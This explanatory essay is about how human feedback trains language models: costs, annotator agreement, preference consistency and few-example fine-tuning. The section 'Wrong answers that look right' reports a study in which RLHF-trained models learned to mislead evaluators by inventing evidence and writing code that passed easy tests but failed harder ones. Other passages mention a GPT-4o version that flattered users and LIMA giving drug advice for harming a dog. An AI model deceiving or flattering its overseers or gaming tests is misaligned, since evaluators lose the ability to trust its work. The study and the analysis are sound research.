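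When a model writes the demonstrations and a filter screens them, people choose the starting topics and the writing model, and they provide the ratings the filter is based on. Contractors might never see most of the demonstrations. The writing model's factual errors pass into the new model if the filter misses them, and it is likely to miss a false claim in fluent prose. The new model also picks up the writing model's habits, such as frequent use of lists.

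The prompts are a less visible problem. A model that invents user requests will produce ones to which it assigns high probability, and real customers may want something else.

Ouyang and colleagues found a similar mismatch with public data. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections that researchers had made by turning existing language tests into instructions. Both models did worse than the one OpenAI had fine-tuned on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations, and contractors preferred InstructGPT's outputs to either model's nearly four times out of five. The collections were full of classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while about 57% of requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming. A synthetic set could have the same problem if nobody compares it with real requests, though the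 FLAN and T0 examples were not synthetic in the modern sense.

### Verifiable rewards

For some tasks, a program can check the answer. It compares the result of a calculation with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests. The resulting score is called a verifiable reward.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed in 2025 how far this could go. It trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from a base model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. There were no demonstrations of how to reason and no reward model of human preferences. (For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added worked examples and also used reward models for general requests.)

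The training compares a model's answers to the same problem with each other. Let r be an answer's reward, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The size and direction of the update depend on

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

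This explains part of the demand for "stumpers". As a model improves, it starts to solve more of its old problems every time, which makes them useless for further training, so developers have to keep buying harder ones. Problems the model never solves are also useless until it begins to solve them occasionally, so the most valuable problems are just beyond what it can do reliably.

People may write the problems, solutions and tests, but they don't look at the model's answers. If the answer key is wrong, training penalises every correct solution. A check on the final result gives full marks to lucky guesses and nonsensical reasoning that reach the right answer. Code can pass incomplete tests and still fail in real use. Most requests have no answer key, which Liu and colleagues give as the reason for continuing to work on reward models, since simple rules often can't capture what people prefer.

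Developers can extend the method by building environments where results can be checked. In a banking test by the company Sierra, which Mercor lists among its benchmarks, an agent handles customer-support cases governed by about 700 interconnected policy documents. People first had to create the simulated bank. The agent's score depends on what happened in the bank's records, such as whether a dispute was resolved.

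### Rubrics and model graders

Rubrics bring part of this method to work that no program can check. A model, the grader, reads each new answer and decides for each criterion on the expert's list whether the answer meets it. In a simple version, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ wᵢ gᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight the expert gave to criterion i, and gᵢ is 1 if the grader judges that the criterion is met and 0 if not. Suppose a lawyer gives 5 points for naming the right statute, 5 for pointing out that a deadline has passed and 1 for staying under two pages. A memo under two pages that names the right statute but doesn't mention the deadline scores 6/11, or about 0.55.

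The expert still decides which criteria matter and how much, while the grader checks whether a particular answer meets them. The rubric may be incomplete. One for the bear story might give points for the beach, the seal and the return home, and a dull story with all three would get full marks. The grader may also misread the answer, but a rubric, unlike a single overall score, at least lets a developer see which criterion the grader got wrong.

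LMUnit is a family of models that grade answers by breaking a request into criteria and testing each answer against them. Liu and colleagues regard LMUnit as much more robust than reward models that output only a score. On RewardBench 2, a test in which a judge has to pick the best of several answers, the stronger LMUnit model scored 82.1 in 2025, while the best general-purpose chatbot in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 77.2. But on the part of the test about following precise instructions, LMUnit scored 54.4 and Gemini 55.3. Criteria apparently did little to help the grader check precise instructions, although one would expect them to help there.

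### How many hours did Mercor's customers buy?

Developers seldom publish how much of their feedback comes from people, but some of their spending is known. The most-quoted figure is the $614 million that Mercor took in during the first half of 2026, which comes from financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that came from companies that make foundation models, and Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

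A Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, misstates the figure as a year-on-year increase of 70%. In the original, half a year's revenue was 70% higher than revenue for all of 2025. This puts 2025 revenue at about $361 million and means that average monthly revenue more than tripled.

According to 茄子, Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. For the half-year, that is about $409 million. Mercor gives its average contracted rate as $90 an hour, so the money would have bought

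$409 million / $90 ≈ 4.5 million hours

That is the working time of about 4,400 full-time workers. If 30,000 contractors shared it equally, each worked about six hours a week.

The hourly rate is the weakest part of this estimate. Mercor doesn't explain how it calculates the average. If every contract counts equally, a surgeon who works for two hours counts as much as an accountant who works for two hundred, and the average may be well above what a typical hour costs. Mercor's *Business Domain Expert*, a job listing for people in marketing, accounting and similar fields, offers $60 to $80 an hour. At $60, the same money would pay for 6.8 million hours. The rate is also from late in the year, and some contractors may be paid by the task.

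The share of revenue paid to contractors matters less. Mercor's gross margin was about 27% last year and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, so contractors can't have received much more than 73% of revenue. At $90 an hour, a 73% share would add about half a million hours.

The total is at least consistent with Mercor's other figures. 茄子 reports that revenue in June was running at $2 billion a year. Two thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day, close to the $4 million Mercor now says it pays out. The half-year average was lower, about $2.3 million a day, because the company was growing quickly.

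Dzieza's retail expert worked under limits of three and a half to eight hours per task. At that rate, 4.5 million hours would yield between 570,000 and 1.3 million tasks, fewer than the 1.4 million comparisons Meta had for Llama 2 alone. Some of the hours also produce no training data. The business listing, for example, is for a one-off study to measure models, in which 25 experts each complete a task and then rank five models' attempts at it.

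### Why spending rises while the human share falls

The share of feedback signals that come directly from people can fall while spending on their work rises, because spending depends on hours and wages. If a company replaces a million quick comparisons with 100,000 rubrics that take four hours each, it gets a tenth as many items from people but probably pays much more for them. If model graders then apply each rubric to thousands of answers, only a tiny share of all signals comes directly from people.

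The same reuse makes an expert's hour worth more to the buyer. A rubric that takes four hours to write at $90 an hour costs $360. If it is used to grade 10,000 answers, that comes to 3.6 cents per answer, plus the cost of running the grader. Many companies would pay a lawyer $360 for such a rubric, though few would pay that much to have one memo graded.

Mercor's chief executive makes a similar argument. Foody (2025), in *Unlocking human potential in the AI economy*, writes that professionals will teach an agent a task once so that the agent can do it a million times. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, adds that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He has a commercial interest in this claim because he sells that knowledge, but models do still fail at much professional work. The best model on Mercor's list scores 27.4%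 on a set of 1,749 legal tasks that attorneys wrote for the company Harvey. Developers have a reason to buy lawyers' time as long as such gaps remain and customers will pay for a model that closes them.

Investors have accepted the argument so far. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that the company raised $750 million in November, at twice its valuation a year earlier. In NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*, Foody says gross sales were $250 million in the latest month, about two and a half times the monthly average for the first half of the year.

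This growth could reverse. A handful of laboratories provide nearly all the revenue, and any of them might bring the work in-house or automate it. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March. Some researchers expect simulated workplaces, where software checks the outcome, to replace human feedback for some tasks. Mercor is preparing for this change, and in July it announced the purchase of Deeptune, a start-up that recreates companies' software so that agents can practise in it.

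Mercor's forecasts imply that contractors will receive a smaller share of its revenue. The company reportedly expects its gross margin to reach 46% next year and 56% in 2030, which would leave contractors with at most 44% of revenue in 2030, compared with about two thirds now. Their total pay would still rise if revenue grew by more than about half by then, and at its present growth rate Mercor would exceed that within months.

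## How reliable is a single human judgement?

Reward models, AI graders and rubrics all extend a few human judgements to many answers, along with any mistakes in those judgements. Developers can seldom check a contractor's judgement against a known right answer, but they can ask a second contractor and see whether the two agree.

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time.

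### What 72.6% agreement implies

Suppose that one output in each pair really is better, and that each contractor picks it with the same probability p, making mistakes independently of everyone else. Two contractors then agree if both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.726

The solution is p ≈ 0.84, so each contractor is wrong about one time in six. The information in one comparison is then

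1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.36 bits

A contractor who never made mistakes would supply a full bit with each judgement. The earlier maximum of 77 kilobytes for InstructGPT's rankings assumed such contractors, so the real amount is well below it.

If this model is right, asking more people would make the judgement more reliable. A majority of three contractors would be right 93% of the time, and a majority of five 97%. The reward model also looks better. Even a flawless one would match an individual contractor's choice only 84% of the time, because the contractor would be wrong the other 16%. OpenAI's reward model matched the contractors it had learned from 72.4% of the time, about as often as another contractor would.

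In some pairs of outputs, neither is better. Suppose all contractors agree on 45% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 55%, because half of them like short answers and half like long ones. Two contractors picked at random would agree about 72.5% of the time. Their disagreements would come from taste rather than error, and asking five people instead of one would only show which taste is more common among the people the company happened to hire.

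Contractors can also agree because they made the same mistake. If both believe a confidently stated falsehood, the agreement rate makes them look more accurate than they are.

OpenAI also hired a second group of contractors, who produced no training data and took no screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, which implies under the error model that each was right 87% of the time. The screened group agreed less often, even though OpenAI had chosen its members partly for agreeing with its researchers. This is weak evidence against screening, because the two groups may have judged different outputs, but it does show how much the agreement rate can vary for unknown reasons.

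### When the two answers are nearly equal

Annotators agree less often when two answers are close in quality, and better models produce answers that are closer in quality. Touvron and colleagues found that as Llama 2 improved, its annotators rated the two answers as nearly equal in a growing share of pairs.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a verdict carries less information when the two answers are closer in quality. If one answer scores 2 points above the other, 88% of verdicts favour it, and each verdict carries about 0.47 bits. If the difference is half a point, 62% of verdicts favour the better answer, and each carries about 0.04 bits. A developer would then need roughly eleven comparisons to get as much information as one provides at a 2-point difference. A wrong verdict does less harm when the answers are so close, but the developer pays the contractor just as much for it.

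A choice alone doesn't show whether the preference was strong or slight. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to infer the strength from other clues, such as response time, since people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Because some people are simply quicker than others, the method compares response times only within a similar group of judgements, such as those from one annotator. In simulations where the researchers knew the true preferences, it performed as well as the usual method with 61% to 83% of the data. The saving could be smaller in practice, because interruptions make contractors' response times less regular than simulated ones.

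### Why annotators disagree

Researchers need several people's judgements of the same pair to find out why people disagree. MultiPref is a public dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four judgements each. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset has 12,000 pairs, each scored by three to five people.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Diverging Preferences* that annotators favoured different answers, with at least one holding more than a slight preference, in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

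The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, the models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one wrote 356 words while the other wrote 53. Formatting came up in 20% and 32% of the disagreements, respectively, and literary taste in 14% and 22%.

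Ambiguous prompts accounted for 20% and 22%. For example, one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One answer described what such a server is like, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable responses to the prompt. Adding more contractors wouldn't settle which one the user wanted, though asking the user might.

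Disagreements about values showed up mainly in refusals. For example, annotators differed over whether a model should explain acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet or refuse to answer. In MultiPref, 16% of disagreements involved a refusal on safety grounds, while in HelpSteer2 none did. How often contractors disagree over values therefore depends heavily on which prompts the developer gives them.

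Factual errors and other faults in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Some annotators miss such a fault, and others notice it but think it minor. Of the causes listed, this is the closest to careless labelling. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise.

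The conclusion is probably right about ambiguous prompts, where anyone can see the two readings. It is less secure for style, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text and almost any two answers differ in length. If a contractor had clicked at random on the necklace question, the resulting disagreement would have looked exactly like one about length. The samples were also small. The team developed its categories on 100 disagreements from each dataset and tested them on 50 more from each. Three of the researchers separately labelled the causes in the test samples and agreed only moderately.

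Reward models tend to hide disagreement between annotators. One of the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores rated the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart on a five-point scale when annotators agreed on which was better, and 1.34 points apart when they strongly preferred opposite answers. When annotators are evenly split, reinforcement learning therefore pushes the language model towards one answer nearly as hard as when they are unanimous. Training on every annotator's label instead of the combined one did not solve the problem, but a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was better at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

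### Does the same person give the same answer twice?

The published agreement rate for InstructGPT's contractors, 72.6%, measures only how often they agreed with each other, which makes it hard to tell carelessness from differences in taste. Having them judge the same pairs again a month later would have helped. If they had matched their own earlier verdicts only 72.6% of the time, their disagreements with each other could all have been noise. If they had matched them every time, the disagreements would have come from stable differences between people.

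Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some contractors' answers are not preferences. They point out that training on feedback assumes that a person has a preference between two outputs and that the task brings it out. Survey research gives reasons to doubt both. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who were asked the same political question months apart often gave answers with little relation to each other. Many seem to have had no opinion and to have answered out of politeness. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases people do care but form their view on the spot, so it depends on what the wording brings to mind. For example, a treatment sounds better when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% death rate.

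A third possibility is that annotators have stable views but interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Each will answer consistently, so repeating the question won't reveal the misunderstanding.

The team looked for inconsistency in PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers on a scale up to 100, and PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. They counted a person's ratings of two very similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 36% of such pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM, the paper has two figures at the same similarity threshold, 20% in the main results and 55% in a robustness check, so the true rate is unclear.

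In 44 PRISM cases, the same person gave clearly different ratings to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as views formed on the spot.

These proportions don't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes, because all 44 cases were chosen for their conflicting ratings. The researchers also classed a case as a non-attitude largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about such content. This criterion nearly guaranteed the result for greetings and other routine exchanges, where all 18 conflicts were classed as non-attitudes.

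Another, more ordinary explanation for the greeting is that the scale is ambiguous. A plain hello could deserve 50 out of 100 because it is unremarkable, or 100 because nothing is wrong with it. A person who changes their mind about how to use the scale may still prefer that greeting to a rude one every time. Most feedback used to train reward models consists of comparisons, which don't require people to use a scale consistently.

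PluriHarms provides stronger evidence, because it concerns requests that matter. It compared each person's ratings within three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent in everything but wording. In 16.7% of cases, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

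Whether such swings damage a model depends on whether they cancel out across annotators. Two of the requests asked how to find weaknesses in a commercial app. Over a fifth of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so averaging enough ratings would have given nearly the same verdict on both wordings. The reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, and hiring more annotators of the same kind would not remove that difference. The difference may come only from the wording, or annotators may have thought ignoring alarms was the more reckless of the two. A single researcher decided which requests counted as equivalent.

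### The 18.6% of verdicts that changed

The most striking claim from Ghafouri and colleagues is that removing the more inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here. The researchers had language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

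inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same person's ratings

A low value means that the person gave similar ratings to everything on one theme. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt, using a rating of 50 as the line between harmful and harmless. They compared the majority verdict of the more consistent half with that of the whole group.

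This measure can penalise good judgement. Suppose one request asks how a reactor's shutdown system works and another asks how to disable it. An annotator who rates them 5 and 95 has correctly told them apart, but their inconsistency score goes up. Someone who rates everything nuclear 90 gets a low inconsistency score. This may partly explain why annotators with low scores rated prompts as more harmful on average. The researchers present that pattern as evidence that inconsistent people are too permissive.

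The appendix lists 17 reversed verdicts when only the consistent half of the annotators votes, which would be 18.6% of about 91 prompts, and 11 when only the inconsistent half votes. The simulation used only the full group and these two halves. A random half would have been a useful comparison, because some verdicts near the threshold will change whenever the panel changes.

According to the paper's abstract, filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points. In the detailed results, however, 13.19 points is the difference between annotators below and above the median, so removing the upper half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

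So the 18.6% shows that the choice of annotators can decide a good many close cases. It doesn't show that the removed annotators lacked preferences or that the remaining ones were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. Either way, their proposal to show each annotator 5% to 8% of items a second time, with at least 20 others in between, is sound. It would add little work and would directly measure how often people contradict themselves.

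### Whose judgement is it?

Removing an annotator for being unusual makes sense only if the developer knows what the annotators are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, annotators apply the designers' standards to cases the designers don't have time to judge. In the evidence role, they give the designers information they lack, about the facts or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, they have a right to help decide how the model should behave, and the designers have a reason to comply even if they disagree.

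| Role | Whom to ask | What disagreement means | One of Coyne's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Someone has misread the designers' wishes | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | People with knowledge of the subject | Someone is mistaken | Is this medication dose correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community is divided, which the developer needs to know | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? |
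| Authority | A random and representative group | The group needs a fair way to decide, such as a vote | Should the model take a position on who won the 2020 US election? |

A high agreement rate is therefore a good sign in the first two rows, but in the other two it may only mean that the developer asked people who are too similar.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers described it as aligned to their own preferences and screened contractors partly for agreement with them. Anthropic's early work was closer to evidence because the company let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not select them for agreement.

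Extension assumes that the designers have a standard to extend, and the agreement figures give reason to doubt this. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, the researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, no more than InstructGPT's contractors did. If researchers disagree on about a quarter of the pairs, contractors who try to imitate a researcher's judgement have no single target.

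Unclear instructions make this worse. InstructGPT's contractors had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that someone reading this can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own conscience or the standards of the public. If three contractors each choose a different reading, their disagreement looks like a difference in values even though the unclear instructions caused it.

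Little public information exists about who the contractors are. Only about half of InstructGPT's contractors answered OpenAI's survey, so nobody outside OpenAI knows the make-up of the rest. This hardly matters if their job is to copy OpenAI's standards, but it is a serious problem for anyone who cites their rankings as evidence of what people in general want, because the contractors were not a random sample of any population.

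A more representative group of annotators would not necessarily be more consistent. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether sex, race, age, education, income and politics predicted an annotator's inconsistency score, and found hardly any effect. Demographic traits may still influence which answers people prefer, and that influence is what matters for representation.

Authority is the most demanding role. A lone contractor has no right to decide how a chatbot treats everyone else, and Coyne argues that a group could acquire that right only if it represented the public and the company agreed to be bound by its decisions. Dropping members who contradict the designers would defeat the purpose. Dropping inconsistent members would too, at least without a better measure of inconsistency, because it would have removed many of the more lenient participants in PluriHarms. People without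 settled views can still be entitled to a say, just as a vote is valid even if the voter decides in the polling booth.

Coyne recommends a different procedure for each kind of question, so that pharmacists judge doses and a public sample judges political neutrality. Someone must then decide what to do when an answer is accurate but offensive. The same conflict arises under a single procedure, but it is usually settled without anyone noticing.

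### Wrong answers that look right

Answers about medication doses and computer programs should be judged by someone who can tell whether they are correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can do this before and after a model has been trained to win their approval.

In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers knew the right answers in both tasks.

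The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments and one with a reward model built from general chatbot comparisons. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the coding model, so they imitated what evaluators do. Evaluators wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded the coding model for passing the two easiest tests available.

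Training made the models more convincing without making them noticeably more accurate. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators' mistakes increased in every version:

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before | After | Wrong outputs they accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
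| Reading, reward from general comparisons | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | | 18.3 points higher |

Evaluators ended up worse than a coin toss in the first row and barely better than one in the second. If mistakes in both directions were equally likely, a verdict with a 40.8% error rate would carry about 0.02 bits, and one with a 48.2% error rate about 0.001. InstructGPT's contractors, at 0.36 bits, look very informative by comparison, although nobody measured their accuracy on questions with known answers in the same way.

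The evaluators' comments suggested how the models misled them. The reading model picked out favourable quotations, invented evidence and built arguments that were consistent but false. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, avoided the mistakes people usually look for and passed the evaluators' simple tests while failing harder ones. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone. Two evaluators who accept the same invented evidence will agree, so checking whether evaluators agree would not catch the error.

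The time limit probably explains much of the damage. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read. In three minutes, an evaluator can do little more than skim and rely on the model's argument. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit. But every evaluator in the test had a time limit, so the results don't show how much of the damage more time would have prevented.

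The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters each, and today's are far more capable. A stronger model gives fewer wrong answers, but those that remain may be more convincing. Developers can now train models with automatic checks where a program or calculation can be tested. The danger is greater in legal, financial or medical work, where a contractor's impression may be the only check. People can approve of poor answers even in everyday conversation, as they did in 2025 before OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

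Professional contractors get hours rather than minutes for a task, but some, like Dzieza's retail expert, have had their time limits cut. Her account includes no measure of how the cuts affected her accuracy. Speed alone is also a poor sign of carelessness, because people decide quickly when the choice is easy.

Tools can help people who have too little time or knowledge. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, labels from annotators who had search engines and chatbots improved a reward model far more than labels from unaided annotators did. This is encouraging, although the experiment measured the reward model and not the annotators' own mistakes.

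Unsupervised use of chatbots is riskier, and it can make the data look better than it is. Suppose half of all verdicts secretly come from one chatbot that is right 84% of the time, as often as the contractors are. In a quarter of all pairs of verdicts, both come from the chatbot and always match. The agreement rate then rises from 72.6% to about 79%, and the contractors' accuracy estimated from the error model rises to 88%, although the verdicts are no more likely to be right.

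## How can so few examples change behaviour so widely?

Contractors' judgements can have a large effect on a model's behaviour, including on requests unlike the ones the contractors saw, even though they are a tiny share of what the model learns from and many of them are wrong.

The few examples clearly have a large effect. Contractors preferred an InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, and a separate group of contractors who had produced no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 by a wide margin. But the test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, so this result doesn't show whether feedback changes how a model responds to requests unlike any that people labelled.

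### A frog in ancient Greece

Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 replied with three more writing exercises in French. They also showed the models a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 produced a set of multiple-choice options, and InstructGPT gave an explanation that was nearly right. Code and languages other than English made up a tiny minority of the fine-tuning data, and contractors generally skipped tasks they lacked the expertise for.

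These examples are weak evidence. They show that feedback can carry over to rare kinds of request, but not how reliably it does. The team picked the prompts by hand to illustrate the point, though it didn't pick among the outputs, and it never measured how often the model succeeded. InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. GPT-3 answered the code question properly about half the time, so the printed example exaggerates the contrast between the two models.

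Other lessons carried over poorly even in English. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several reasons, including that the sock fuels the body. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few prompts with false premises for the model to learn to reject them. An explanation of how feedback spreads therefore has to account for failures like this one as well as the successes.

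### A thousand examples

A stricter test is to remove nearly all the feedback. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's base model LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 pieces of writing from a Reddit forum. They wrote another 200 prompts and answers themselves and adapted 50 from a research collection. They varied the prompts as much as they could but kept the answers in the uniform style of a helpful assistant.

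The thousand examples contain a lot of text because many of the answers were long. The wikiHow articles averaged 1,811 tokens, and the answers total about 685,000 tokens, more than InstructGPT's contractors wrote in over 12,000 demonstrations. But training was brief. Each update used 32 examples, and the team chose the final version from between the fifth and tenth passes through the data, so training adjusted the model's parameters only about 160 to 310 times.

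Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models as they stood in April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as Claude's in 46% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 model-written examples.

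To see how far the training generalised, the researchers graded answers to 20 prompts that had no related example in the training set. Four answers failed and nine were excellent. The proportions were about the same for a random sample of 50 test prompts, where six answers failed and half were excellent. These samples are too small to rule out a moderate drop in quality, but the model could clearly still answer most unfamiliar requests acceptably.

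Safety carried over less well. The training set contained 13 examples of how to refuse a harmful request, in whole or in part. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA responded safely to 80%, but to only six of the ten in which the user had malicious intent. It was less likely to respond safely when the user didn't state that intent openly. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user planned to slip something into a barking dog's food, it recommended a drug and listed the tablet sizes.

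### Thirty conversations

Each of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was one prompt and one answer, yet the model could hold a conversation and refer back to earlier parts of it, though unreliably. In six of ten test conversations, it stopped following the request within three exchanges. The team then added 30 example dialogues, retrained from the base model and held ten new conversations from the same starting prompts.

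| | Replies graded | Excellent | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, no dialogues | 42 | 45.2% | 15 |
| 1,030 examples, 30 of them dialogues | 46 | 76.1% | 1 |

The researchers graded the replies themselves. The 42 and 46 replies are also not independent tests, because one early mistake can spoil the rest of a conversation. Still, a fall from 15 failures to one is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers saw something similar after training the model on six examples of answers in a prescribed structure, such as a product page with fixed headings. The model could then write a marketing plan under the headings a user had asked for, though the training set contained no marketing plans.

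Adding more of the same kind of data helped much less. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the team used up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples, and ChatGPT's grades for the quality of the answers stayed level. The thirty dialogues helped because they showed the model something the other examples lacked.

Zhou and colleagues explain these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this view, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning only teaches it which familiar format to use with users. In the bear story example, fine-tuning would only have to make the story more likely than a second writing exercise.

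If so, little feedback should be needed, because choosing among existing behaviours takes far less information than creating one. If a base model could write in a million styles, 20 bits would be enough to pick one, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. InstructGPT's results partly fit this. When OpenAI added well-chosen worked examples to the start of GPT-3's prompts, without changing the model, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%.

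### What more examples add

The hypothesis is about knowledge and ability, but LIMA's main evidence was people's preference for its answers, and a preference test can evidently miss a threefold difference in accuracy. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested ability directly. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. On new problems of the same kind, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24%.

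The researchers also varied the number of examples, and found that accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant that depends on the model and the task. If b were 5, for instance, doubling the accuracy would take 2⁵ = 32 times as many examples. Returns diminish quickly under such a law, but they don't stop after the first thousand. (The law must eventually fail, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.)

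Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling. That continued fall is better evidence than the correlation Raghavendra and colleagues also report between total mistakes and reasoning mistakes in mathematics (r² = 0.98). The correlation adds little, because the figure for formatting mistakes was 0.93 and each figure rests on only four versions of the model.

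Fine-tuning can also teach facts, to a limited extent. The team trained the model on a question and answer about each of 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They then tested it on questions that required a further step, such as who that artist's father is. The base model's score on these rose from 12% to 37%. The score of a copy first trained on multi-step questions about older material rose from 27% to 55%. Both still invented details about the events. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) concludes from other research that forcing new knowledge into a model during fine-tuning makes such inventions more common.

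In later experiments, different kinds of feedback taught different things. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, ran over 1,000 fine-tuning experiments with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, the best mix contained a growing share of comparisons, but leaving out demonstrations altogether seriously harmed performance in mathematics. The base model tended to answer without showing any steps, and comparisons alone did not teach it the required format. Using a tenth of the budget or less for demonstrations fixed this. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result in a model with a billion parameters, where a little supervision taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

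### How many bits does a model need?

Part of this dispute comes from vague words such as "knowledge" and "ability". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity that can be estimated:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, using θ, is at least δ }

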